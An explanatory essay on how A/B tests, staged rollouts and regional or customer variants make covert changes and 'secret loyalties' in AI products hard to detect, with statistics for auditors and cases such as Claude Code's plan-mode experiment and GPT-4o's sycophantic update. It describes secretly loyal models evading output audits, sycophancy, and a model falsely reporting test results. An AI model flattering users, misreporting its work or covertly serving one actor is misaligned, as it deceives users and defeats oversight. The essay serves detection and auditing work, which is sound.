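# A/B testing and regional or customer-specific model variants as cover for covert changes

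## Why users of one AI product get different answers

Two people who send the same question to the same AI product often get different answers. If both ask a chatbot whether their country should tax carbon emissions, one might get a balanced account of the arguments while the other gets an answer that leans against the tax, and neither can tell why from what is on the screen.

Two users of the same AI product can get different answers for many reasons, most of them ordinary. The software picks its words partly at random, and tiny rounding differences on the server can change which words it picks. The product may draw on one user's earlier chats, or one user may have asked it in the settings to be blunt. The company may be running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions to compare the results (Anthropic has run one in Claude Code, its coding tool). It may also be partway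 through a staged rollout, where a change goes to a growing share of users and the company can still reverse it. One user may live in a country whose rules require a different version, or use the product through an employer that bought its own configuration. Something may be broken. Someone with access may also have deliberately altered the product for some users and hidden the change. From outside, this looks much like the other causes, so anyone who suspects it has to rule those out first.

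A *variant* is one version of an AI product as it reaches a user. It consists of the model weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and the prompts, settings, filters and surrounding software. *Differential serving* means giving different users different variants under the same product name.

### What a product name refers to

OpenAI offers software developers whatever model ChatGPT currently runs for its subscribers, under the name "chat-latest". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four updates to "chat-latest" between June 24 and November 24, 2026. OpenAI also changed its description of what the name points to, from ChatGPT's "Instant" model in June to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers in August, and by October to the latest model for business customers as well.

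OpenAI's "snapshots" let a customer lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent, and some have a date in their names. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists only one snapshot for that model, "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. A customer can't tell from that name whether the December model is the same as the September model.

Answers also depend on settings and systems outside the model's weights. Reasoning models have an effort setting, which controls how long they work before answering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the default is high on Claude Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer who switches between them without setting effort changes both the model and the effort level, and the second change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results." Fable 5.2 also runs behind safety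 classifiers, filters that can decline a request. A developer can have an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answer the declined requests, and the people who use the developer's app may never be told.

The software around a model also affects its answers. On November 24, OpenAI released healthcare configurations that pair existing models with software for clinical questions and send their web searches to a dedicated index of medical sources. Bugs can cause differences too. On September 25, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, handled pictures, and it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models on pictures just before and just after the fix could have found a real difference in behaviour that nobody intended.

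A product's own model label does not reliably show which variant a user got. *Ask Again* (2026) uses about 20,000 answers from each of ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity, collected by asking the same questions repeatedly. Perplexity's records carried no model label. Gemini's showed "Flash" in 19,861 cases, "3.5 Flash" in 93 and nothing in 46. ChatGPT's showed the same label in all but four. Answers with different labels were slightly less alike than answers with matching labels on ChatGPT, though this rests on only 196 pairs, and slightly more alike on Gemini. A label can therefore change when the answers barely do. It also leaves out the prompt, the filters and the settings, any of which can change while the label stays the same.

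### Chance and rounding

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, a process called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at 0.5, and about 98% and 2% at 0.1. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

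One different token early in an answer changes the probabilities of everything after it, so answers diverge quickly. Of the three services in *Ask Again*, Gemini repeated itself word for word most often, and it did so in only 0.062% of the pairs of answers to the same question. If two users compare answers about a carbon tax and find different wording, that alone is not evidence that they were given different models.

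A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which a computer adds them can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A model's calculations contain enormous numbers of such sums.

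A user's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the chip splits up its sums. Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that when a model generates text, the server gives exactly the same output for exactly the same set of requests. The differences therefore don't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which was a popular explanation.

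The company measured the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical.

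The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the fix. So reproducible answers are technically possible, at least when the provider keeps the hardware and software unchanged, and a provider that doesn't offer them has chosen to avoid the slowdown.

Hardware can also change the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses vary with the number and version of the graphics chips, and that the effect is largest in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured token probabilities directly on small open-weight models, found much larger shifts for tokens of middling probability than for tokens whose probability was close to 0 or 1.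 That makes sense because rounding rarely changes which token is chosen when one is nearly certain, but it can when two are about equally likely, as may well happen when an answer could open with the case for a tax or the case against it.

Testers are also losing controls that would help them compare variants. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for Fable 5.2. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting a temperature for its reasoning model raises no error but has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested this by sending one problem to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature zero. Both final answers were correct and had the same value, but the derivations differed token by token and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. GPT-6 Astra also does not provide log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated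 each token. Testers could use these to compare two users' variants fairly directly, but without them they have to collect and count many answers.

### Memory, place and time

Some differences come from what the product has stored about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) documents that ChatGPT can save a detail about someone as a "memory" without being asked, such as a remark about preferring work-life balance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which remarks it keeps. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which tested whether ChatGPT answers Republican and Democratic personas differently, therefore used three new accounts and kept memory switched off on one of them.

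Auditors often skip the consumer product and use the API, the interface through which other software sends requests straight to a model. This avoids the memory problem, but the results may not hold for the consumer product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which identical prompts drew different responses from bare model calls and from real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions. A clean result through the API is decent evidence about the API, but much weaker evidence about what the two people with the carbon-tax question saw.

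A user's location can affect the answer even when the question doesn't mention a place. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) measured this effect by sending identical questions from connections in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each question was sent twice from every location to measure random variation between answers, and the Canadian connection was tested again three days later to check for drift. Any claim that two groups of users get different treatment needs similar repeated requests, because without them the tester may mistake random variation for a difference in treatment.

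*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, puts the sources of variation into one equation. If Y is some score for an answer, such as how many brands it mentions, then

Var(Y) = σ²(tokens) + σ²(phrasing) + σ²(model) + σ²(version and time) + σ²(interactions)

Each term is the part of the total variance that comes from one source: the random draw, the wording of the question, the choice of model, changes in the model over time, or combinations of these. Repeating a question averages out only the first term. The version-and-time term is a systematic shift, but it is easy to mistake for noise in data from a single occasion. It seems to be negligible over a few minutes. *Ask Again* found practically no correlation between the time separating two answers and their similarity, but its repeats mostly finished within about ten minutes, so it doesn't show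 what happens over weeks.

The equation has no term for the user. That is reasonable enough for auditing brand recommendations, but a tester looking for differential serving has to separate the user's effect from the effects of all the other terms.

### How many answers a comparison needs

In the carbon tax example, suppose a tester collects answers from two groups of accounts and has readers mark each answer as slanted or not. If one group gets slanted answers more often, the difference could be real or due to chance.

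A statistical test can go wrong in two ways. It can flag an honest provider, and the probability of that is the *false-alarm rate*. It can also miss a difference that is really there. The probability that it catches such a difference is its *power*. Researchers commonly settle for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, and for those settings there is a rule simple enough to memorise. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gave it for medical trials. For yes-or-no outcomes it reads

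n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

where n is the number of answers needed *in each group*, δ is the difference between the two rates, and p is their average.

The 16 follows from the test's false-alarm and detection rates. The observed gap between two groups varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of √(2s²/n), where s² is the variance of a single answer and n is the number of answers per group. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test flags a difference when the observed gap exceeds about 2 standard errors. To flag a difference 80% of the time, the true gap δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so δ = 2.84 × √(2s²/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.84² × s²/δ², or about 16 s²/δ². For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes.

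If one group gets slanted answers 10% of the time and the other 15%, then p is 0.125, δ is 0.05, and n is 700 answers per group. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many answers. Lehr also gave multipliers for stricter tests, such as 36 instead of 16 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 95%.

| Rates of slanted answers | Answers per group (5% false alarms, 80% power) | Answers per group (1% false alarms, 95% power) |
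|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 700 | 1,575 |
| 10% and 12.5% | about 2,560 | about 5,750 |
| 10% and 11% | about 15,000 | about 33,800 |

The figures in the table are best cases because they assume the tester already knows which accounts belong in which group. If only one in ten accounts in the second group actually gets the 15% variant, that group's overall rate falls to 10.5%, and the number of answers required rises from 700 to about 59,000. The rule also assumes that the answers are independent. Seven hundred answers from one account, all influenced by the same stored memories, would tell the tester mostly about that user rather than the group.

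Testing more topics also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks twenty unrelated political topics at the 5% significance level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the provider treats all users identically.

The simple test checks whether two groups get the same rate, and an honest provider running an A/B test can fail it because the rates really do differ. An accuser has to reject the hypothesis that the output comes from any one of many legitimate configurations, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis, and 700 answers are not enough to do that.

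### Covert changes and secret loyalties

A *covert change* is a deliberate change to an AI system's behaviour that someone conceals from people entitled to know about it. This excludes bugs, which are unintended, and slants that the company announces. An A/B test that users never hear about is deliberate, but whether it counts as a covert change depends on what those users had a right to know.

A *secret loyalty* is a narrower category than a covert change. It is an undisclosed, intentionally caused tendency of an AI system to advance a particular actor's interests. If a company quietly shortened some customers' answers to save money, that could be a covert change, but the model would not have a tendency to advance anyone's interests. A model would have a secret loyalty if someone intentionally made it slant its answers about carbon taxes to benefit an oil company and didn't disclose this.

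*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the main statement of the problem. They argue that market pressure and public scrutiny can perhaps deal with an *overt* loyalty, which a company writes into its published rules for the model. A secret loyalty escapes that oversight by design, so they want technical defences. They report that researchers can already build proof-of-concept secret loyalties that evade audits based on a model's outputs alone. They also point to a deployed model, Grok 4, that looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, called the behaviour unintended. This is the closest real example, and although everyone could see the behaviour, whether it was intended was an open question.

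According to the summary of the paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, loyalties vary in what triggers them, from one narrow cue to the model's own continuous reading of the situation, and in what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges useful. The agenda has five parts: building test models with known loyalties, trying existing defences on them, finding out which attacks are practical, checking whether the safety monitors can themselves be compromised, and learning to find and remove a loyalty afterwards. These all concern the model, but when a provider serves different models to different users, an auditor first has to establish whether the model being tested is the one users get.

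*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), which uses "integrity" to mean freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, ranks systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That is plausible when everyone gets the same variant, but if only some users get the slanted one, the standard evaluations may never test it.

A covert change could come from a lone insider, a company's leadership, or a government that compels the company. An insider is someone whose job gives them access to the systems that train or serve a model. An insider acting alone has to deceive colleagues, and doing so generally deceives users and outside auditors too. Leaders can order a change openly within a small team and need to deceive only the people outside it. Under a government order, the staff who carry it out know what they are doing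 and may have a legal duty to keep quiet, so the people deceived are mainly users and auditors. Good internal records could expose a lone insider, but they help much less when the people who control the records ordered the change.

Writers disagree about which actors pose the greatest threat. Banerjee and Aarne name nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations, but don't list a company's own leaders separately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* puts those leaders first. It argues that a chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI systems could make the next generation of models secretly loyal without anyone else knowing. The argument depends a good deal on that replacement, because if engineers still checked every release, the chief executive would have to get the change past them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers a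 foreign state that subverts a widely used American model while the United States remains largely unaware. If that state worked through a recruited employee, detecting the change would be an insider problem, though the insider would have more funding.

### What "cover" means

Cover here means anything that makes a covert change hard to tell from ordinary practice. Nobody has to create it, because people already expect answers to differ. The user who got the slanted carbon-tax answer therefore has no particular reason to complain, and if she does, a support agent can truthfully tell her that answers vary. She also has no fixed baseline for comparison, because the product may have been given new weights, a new prompt or a new filter since she used it last month. There is always a possible innocent explanation, such as chance, her saved memories or an experiment that has since ended. Each of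 these explains some users' answers on most days, so it is hard to rule out in her case.

No publicly documented case shows an insider at an AI company using an experiment, a rollout or a regional version to hide a covert change. It is unclear how reassuring that is, because outsiders can currently check very little. This difficulty also hurts honest companies. A provider wrongly accused of slanting its answers can't clear itself by rerunning the question, since the answer will differ again. Unless it recorded which variant the complaining user got, its denial will sound the same as a guilty company's.

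## How experiments and staged rollouts assign versions to users

When a company tries out a new version on 2% of its users, its software works out from the account identifier which version to give a user each time they send a request, so the company doesn't need a list of who is in the 2%. Spotify (2020) and Statsig, which sells experimentation software, describe nearly the same method.

OpenAI used Statsig for its own A/B tests, and on September 2, 2025 it announced that it was buying the company, subject to regulatory approval (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). Statsig's public documentation is therefore probably a decent guide to how OpenAI assigns ChatGPT users to versions, though OpenAI may do it differently by now.

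### One request, step by step

Suppose a company is testing new instructions for its chatbot, and a user asks whether her country should tax carbon emissions. The software joins her account identifier, say "user-4821", to a piece of text unique to the experiment, such as the experiment's name. Engineers call this text a *salt*. The software then puts the combined text through a hash function, which turns any text into a large number. The number looks random, but the same text always gives the same number.

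Next, the software divides the hash by the number of buckets and keeps the remainder. With 1,000 buckets, the remainder is the last three digits of the hash. A hash of 7,310,614,013 puts her in bucket 13, and a colleague whose hash ends in 642 is in bucket 642. According to Statsig's *How Evaluation Works*, the company usually uses 10,000 buckets, which allows percentages as fine as a hundredth of a percent.

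The company has set aside buckets 0 to 19 for the new instructions, which is 20 buckets out of 1,000, or 2% of users. Her bucket number is below 20, so she gets the new instructions, while her colleague gets the old ones.

The software carries out this decision with a *feature flag*, a remotely controlled setting that turns a behaviour on for chosen users without a new software release. A flag can be on or off, or it can hold a number, a piece of text or the name of a model. The product reads the flag, adds the new instructions to her question and sends both to the model. It also logs an *exposure*, a record that this account was given this arm of the experiment, which the company needs to compare the arms afterwards.

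A user will get the same version tomorrow, because the same identifier and salt give the same hash. Spotify, which has 750 million users and runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, says that a stored table of assignments would need billions of rows, and that hashing makes the table unnecessary. But the assignment lasts only as long as the identifier. Websites often recognise people by a cookie, a small file in the browser, and Microsoft warns that users who clear their cookies can get the other variant.

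If an experiment gives new instructions to 2% of accounts and a user in that group complains, an auditor may open a new account to reproduce the complaint. The new account gets a new identifier, so it has only a 2% chance of being assigned to the same group. The auditor would need 149 new accounts for a 95% chance that at least one got the new instructions, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Even then, nothing on the screen would show which account it was.

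### Many experiments at once

Large products run many experiments at once. Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer (2010) reported in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* that Google evaluated almost every change that might affect users' experience, including changes to the algorithms that rank and select content.

Each experiment has its own salt, so a user's arm in one experiment doesn't predict her arm in another. Twenty independent experiments with two arms each allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different configurations. If every experiment split users evenly, a product with ten million users would have about ten people on each configuration. Two users comparing answers would almost certainly have different configurations.

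The number makes the problem sound worse than it usually is. If each of the twenty experiments gives its new version to only 2% of users, about 67% of users (0.98²⁰) get the standard version of everything. Most experiments are also unrelated to one another. A new layout for the payment page won't change what a chatbot writes about carbon taxes. Spotify cites Microsoft research on hundreds of simultaneous tests in four products. The researchers found no interactions between tests in three of the products, and in the fourth they found them in 0.002% of the combinations checked.

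Companies can also keep experiments apart when they expect a clash, such as two changes to the same recommendation model. Microsoft's result may not carry over to instructions for a language model, because the model processes all its instructions together and a new one can affect how it follows the rest.

### Rollouts, canaries and holdouts

A staged rollout uses the same buckets as an experiment, but the company keeps raising the cut-off. Tyler VanHaren, writing for Statsig, explains that a 30% rollout goes to the first 30% of buckets, so the people who already have the new version keep it as the percentage goes up. With 1,000 buckets, three users would see the following:

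| Share of users | User in bucket 13 | User in bucket 57 | User in bucket 642 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (buckets 0 to 19) | new | old | old |
| 10% (buckets 0 to 99) | new | new | old |
| 50% (buckets 0 to 499) | new | new | old |
| 100% | new | new | new |

A simple rollout therefore moves each user from the old version to the new one once, and back again if the company reverses it. The rollout alone doesn't explain answers that switch back and forth all week. For experiments that share a pool of users, Statsig instead picks the buckets at random, so each new test reaches a different set of people.

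Engineers often call the first small group to get a new version a canary group. If the version crashes or draws complaints, only a few people have used it. The group can also consist of machines. For changes to its basic systems, Google picks machines, and everything running on a chosen machine gets the change. Google Cloud describes a typical experiment as using 1% of the fleet for the experiment and control groups, after which the change spreads in waves. Because assignment depends on the machine and not the account, the same person could get the old version on one request and the new one on the next.

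A *holdout* is a group of users that the company keeps on the old version, often for months, to measure the combined effect of its changes. Suppose a company withholds every new feature from 5% of users for a quarter, and people start to complain that the chatbot has become slanted. If the answers given to the holdout haven't changed, one of the quarter's new features is probably the cause. But if the company also replaced the underlying model for everyone, the holdout can't serve as a reference, because it got the new model too.

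### Checking the assignment

Companies need to check that their assignment works before they trust a result. One standard check is an *A/A test*, in which both groups get the same version. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 unrelated measures, about five should show a statistically significant difference by chance. If thirty do, something the engineers didn't intend is separating the groups.

A *sample-ratio check* compares the number of users in each arm with the number the company planned. If a million people use the product and 2% should get the new version, the logs should show about 20,000 users with that version. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 140, so a count of 19,900 is normal. A count of 19,000 is about seven standard deviations too low, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. Perhaps the new version crashes on some phones before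 it can log that the user received it, in which case the remaining users are no longer a fair sample.

The check is good at catching faults that affect many people, but it won't detect a few accounts in the wrong arm, because a difference that small is well within normal random variation.

### The plan-mode experiment in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer. In plan mode, it writes a plan that the programmer approves or rejects before it changes any code. In March 2026, some users' plans became terse bullet points, and a developer who was building a tool to display these plans found the reason inside the program.

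*Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that Claude Code contained an experiment called "tengu_pewter_ledger", which Anthropic ran through GrowthBook, an experimentation platform. One arm kept the existing instructions, and the other three, "trim", "cut" and "cap", called for progressively shorter plans. The strictest, "cap", limited plans to 40 lines, banned background sections and prose paragraphs, and told the model to "delete prose, not file paths" if a plan ran over the limit. When a user left plan mode, Claude Code sent Anthropic the plan's length, the user's decision and the user's arm.

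The engineer who ran the test explained it publicly and ended it. Anthropic's working notes on the test also became public by accident. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that on March 31, the security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered that the latest version of Claude Code included a file that exposed its full source code. The code was more than 512,000 lines long. Anthropic confirmed the release to reporters and attributed it to human error, according to The Hacker News (2026).

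A comment in *source dump of claude code*, a copy that someone put online, describes the plan-mode test, whose main measure was the average cost of a session. Anthropic's Opus models, which wrote most of the plans, cost five times as much for text they write as for text they read, so shorter plans should save money. But the engineers saw that a 40-line limit could raise costs instead, because a model might write a plan, count the lines and rewrite it, producing more text overall.

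The comment also has figures from before the test. In the two weeks to March 2, the median plan was 4,906 characters long. Users rejected about 20% of plans under 2,000 characters and 50% of those over 20,000. Harder tasks probably lead to both longer plans and more reasons to reject them, so these figures don't show that people dislike long plans.

To make sure the shorter plans did no harm, the engineers tracked how often users gave bad feedback, how many requests a session took and how often the model's tools failed. These sensible measures would not show whether programmers caught fewer of the model's mistakes when they had less to read, which was the article's main objection. The plan is where a human checks the AI's work, and two people on one team could get quite different plans without knowing it. A bad version can also get good test results, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did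 in 2025.

### Why the developer could find it

The developer could identify the experiment because Claude Code assembles its instructions on the user's machine, so every user's installed copy contained the wording for every arm. The experiment's name alone would have been little help. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, an analysis of the exposed code, Anthropic gives some flags obscure names to keep outsiders from working out what they do.

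Another file in the *source dump of claude code* shows that Anthropic's server decided which arm each user got. The program sends Anthropic a description of the user, which can include the device, account, organisation, subscription and email address. It gets back a finished value for each flag and saves these values on the user's disk. A user could therefore look up her own value but not the rule behind it, so she couldn't tell whether a hash had put her in the strictest arm or someone had chosen her by her email address.

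The saved values are also short-lived evidence. Each successful update replaces the whole set, so a flag that Anthropic deletes from its server disappears from the user's disk too. Someone who suspects she is in an experiment needs to copy the file before the experiment ends. Saved values can also outlast a change on the server, because the program often uses a saved value without waiting for a fresh one. At one point, a bug kept long sessions on the values they had started with, so an emergency switch that Anthropic had built to block faulty versions didn't reach them.

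The exposed code contained instructions that only Anthropic's staff received. After engineers measured a new model making false claims in 29–30% of cases, up from 16.7% for an earlier model, they added an instruction to report failed tests honestly, which only the staff version had at that point. The software that builds the public version removes staff-only passages completely, so nobody could have found this instruction by examining the public program. The engineers' notes show that they planned to A/B test some of the other instructions on outside users before giving them to everyone.

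The company usually assembles a web chatbot's instructions on its own servers, so the woman with the carbon-tax question has no program to inspect and no file of saved flags. If a flag on the server changed the chatbot's instructions for her, she would see only the answer. The plan-mode test was about as easy to trace as an experiment on an AI product can be, and tracing it still took someone willing to search through the program.

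The article criticized the lack of any way for users to opt out. Anthropic's *Environment variables* now documents several settings that stop Claude Code from fetching flags, so every flag takes its built-in default. On November 6, Anthropic (2026) added another that stops the fetching but leaves the program's usage reports on. Most sessions that run through outside cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock, don't fetch the flags either.

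A tester can use this to run the same task several times with fetching on and several times with it off. If the plans are short only when fetching is on, a flag is probably responsible. However, switching fetching off also removes some features, so the two versions differ in more than their experiments. It also doesn't affect anything Anthropic changes on its servers, including the model.

### The 2% test of the Pro plan

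On April 22, 2026, Anthropic changed its pricing page without announcing the change. Claude Code had been part of the $20-a-month Pro plan, but the new page offered it only with the Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month. Willison (2026) reported in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, a blog post from that day, that the Internet Archive's copy from the previous day still listed Claude Code under Pro.

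Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, wrote on Twitter that this was a small test on about 2% of new signups and that existing subscribers weren't affected. Willison didn't believe the figure, because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new page. Anthropic changed the page back within a few hours. Avasare then said that updating the public page and the documentation for the test had been a mistake. He didn't say that the test itself was over, and Willison thought it was still running.

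Avasare's explanation may well have been true. An experiment can limit a new offer to 2% of the people who sign up, but Anthropic had changed the public page for every visitor, which looked like good evidence against the explanation. A single new Pro subscriber who still had Claude Code could have shown that the change didn't apply to everyone. Checking the 2% figure would have been much harder. To tell 2% from 5% with reasonable confidence, someone would have needed to hear from more than two hundred new subscribers, and only Anthropic knew who they were.

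### Checking an innocent explanation

"You were probably in an experiment" is a convenient answer to a complaint. It is often true, though at a company that runs thousands of experiments a year, the person who gives it may not know which one. It is more specific than "answers vary", and the company can check it if it recorded the experiment's salt and range of buckets at the time. Anyone with both and the user's identifier can recalculate the user's bucket. If the woman with the slanted answer was in bucket 642, a test on buckets 0 to 19 can't have caused it. Without a record from the time, someone could later choose a salt that puts her in the tested range.

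Who else got the version is also evidence, because random assignment takes no account of people's politics or employers. If a version goes to 2% of users at random, the chance that five particular colleagues all get it is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Five people in one office all getting the slanted answer would therefore seem to rule out an experiment that assigns each person separately. But a company can hash the organisation's identifier instead of each person's, and Statsig's software allows this. Everyone in the office then gets the same version, and the chance that all five get this one is 2%. An investigator has to find out which identifier the company hashed before drawing any conclusion from the pattern.

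A properly run experiment also leaves a control group of people who got the old version during the same weeks and should otherwise be much like those who got the new one. This allows a better comparison than an outsider can make with a few test accounts. The experiment may also have an owner and a stated reason. The notes on the plan-mode test describe what the engineers were changing, what they hoped to save and what they thought could go wrong, and a colleague could have questioned any of it. But such notes contain only what their writer was willing to put down, so an investigator would still want to compare them with the instructions that users actually received.

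Claude Code logs an exposure when a flag's value comes from an experiment, but not when the company sets the flag by a fixed rule, such as one covering everyone on a certain plan. Investigators therefore need the history of each flag's settings, including who changed them and when, as well as the exposure logs. They would have to get both from the company they are investigating. Claude Code fetches its flags from Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, its outside supplier, was to make Statsig's staff OpenAI employees.

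## Why a developer's own measurements can miss a changed version

A company that suspects one of its own versions can investigate it much more easily than an outsider can, because it has the flag settings, the exposure logs, the earlier version and millions of conversations. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both released versions that behaved worse than they intended, and some lasted for weeks while engineers looked for the cause. There is no sign that anyone was hiding anything, but these accidents give a rough idea of how long an altered version can last even when staff want to find it.

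### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI ran each candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced staff also chatted with it at length in what they called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product.

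The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against the good results and decided to launch the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company's engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one that stood out in the A/B test was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In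 OpenAI's milder account, hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

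OpenAI's A/B test correctly showed that users liked the new version. But the company had also added users' ratings to the training rewards, so it had partly trained the update to win the kind of approval the test measured. The good results were therefore weak evidence that the answers were better. A test of approval won't catch a change that people like. For example, a well-written answer that leans against a carbon tax might get as many thumbs up as a balanced one.

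An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one, so if a model drifts a little with each release, each test measures only the latest change. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it made no special effort to announce it, and the release notes included few details about what had changed. Users who thought ChatGPT had become strange that weekend had to work out for themselves whether they were using a new version or imagining the difference.

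### How a small group disappears in an average

GPT-4o's flattery reached everyone who used the default model. A change that affects few conversations is much harder to see in a company's overall figures.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the new version in an A/B test gives altered answers in 0.2% of its conversations. Users approve of 50% of the normal answers and only 30% of the altered ones. The approval rate for the whole arm then falls by 0.2% of 20 points, which is 0.04 points, from 50% to 49.96%. Under the sample-size rule from the opening section, the company needs

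n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0004² = 25,000,000

rated conversations in each arm. If the arm contained 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and one in a hundred of them rated a conversation each week, the company would collect 100,000 ratings a week. The test would take almost five years.

The number of ratings needed per arm is inversely proportional to the square of the share of conversations affected. If the same drop affected 1% of conversations, the company would need a million ratings per arm, and at 10% it would need 10,000.

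An engineer who already knows which kind of conversation is affected needs far less data. To tell 30% approval from 50%, she needs about 96 rated conversations of that kind in each arm. Since they make up 0.2% of the total, she would need roughly 48,000 rated conversations in each arm, instead of 25 million.

An analyst usually doesn't know which topic a change affects, but she can split the data by topic and check each one. With 1,000 topics, she needs a stricter threshold to keep the risk of any false alarm to about 5%, which raises the number of rated conversations needed to only about 290 per topic in each arm. A large company can do this, and it works if the altered answers share a topic. If they share a type of customer instead, splitting by topic won't reveal them.

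A company can also count rare events directly instead of relying on ratings. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this would be about 560,000 people. The company would need only about 34,000 users in each arm of a test to notice that share doubling to 0.14%. But earlier that year, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and nobody was searching conversations for psychological distress.

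OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the amount didn't look especially alarming at the time.

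Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the engineers found that most of them came from one group of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per answer about 78 times higher than elsewhere. The source was obvious once someone had split the answers by personality. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for the Nerdy personality. The reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

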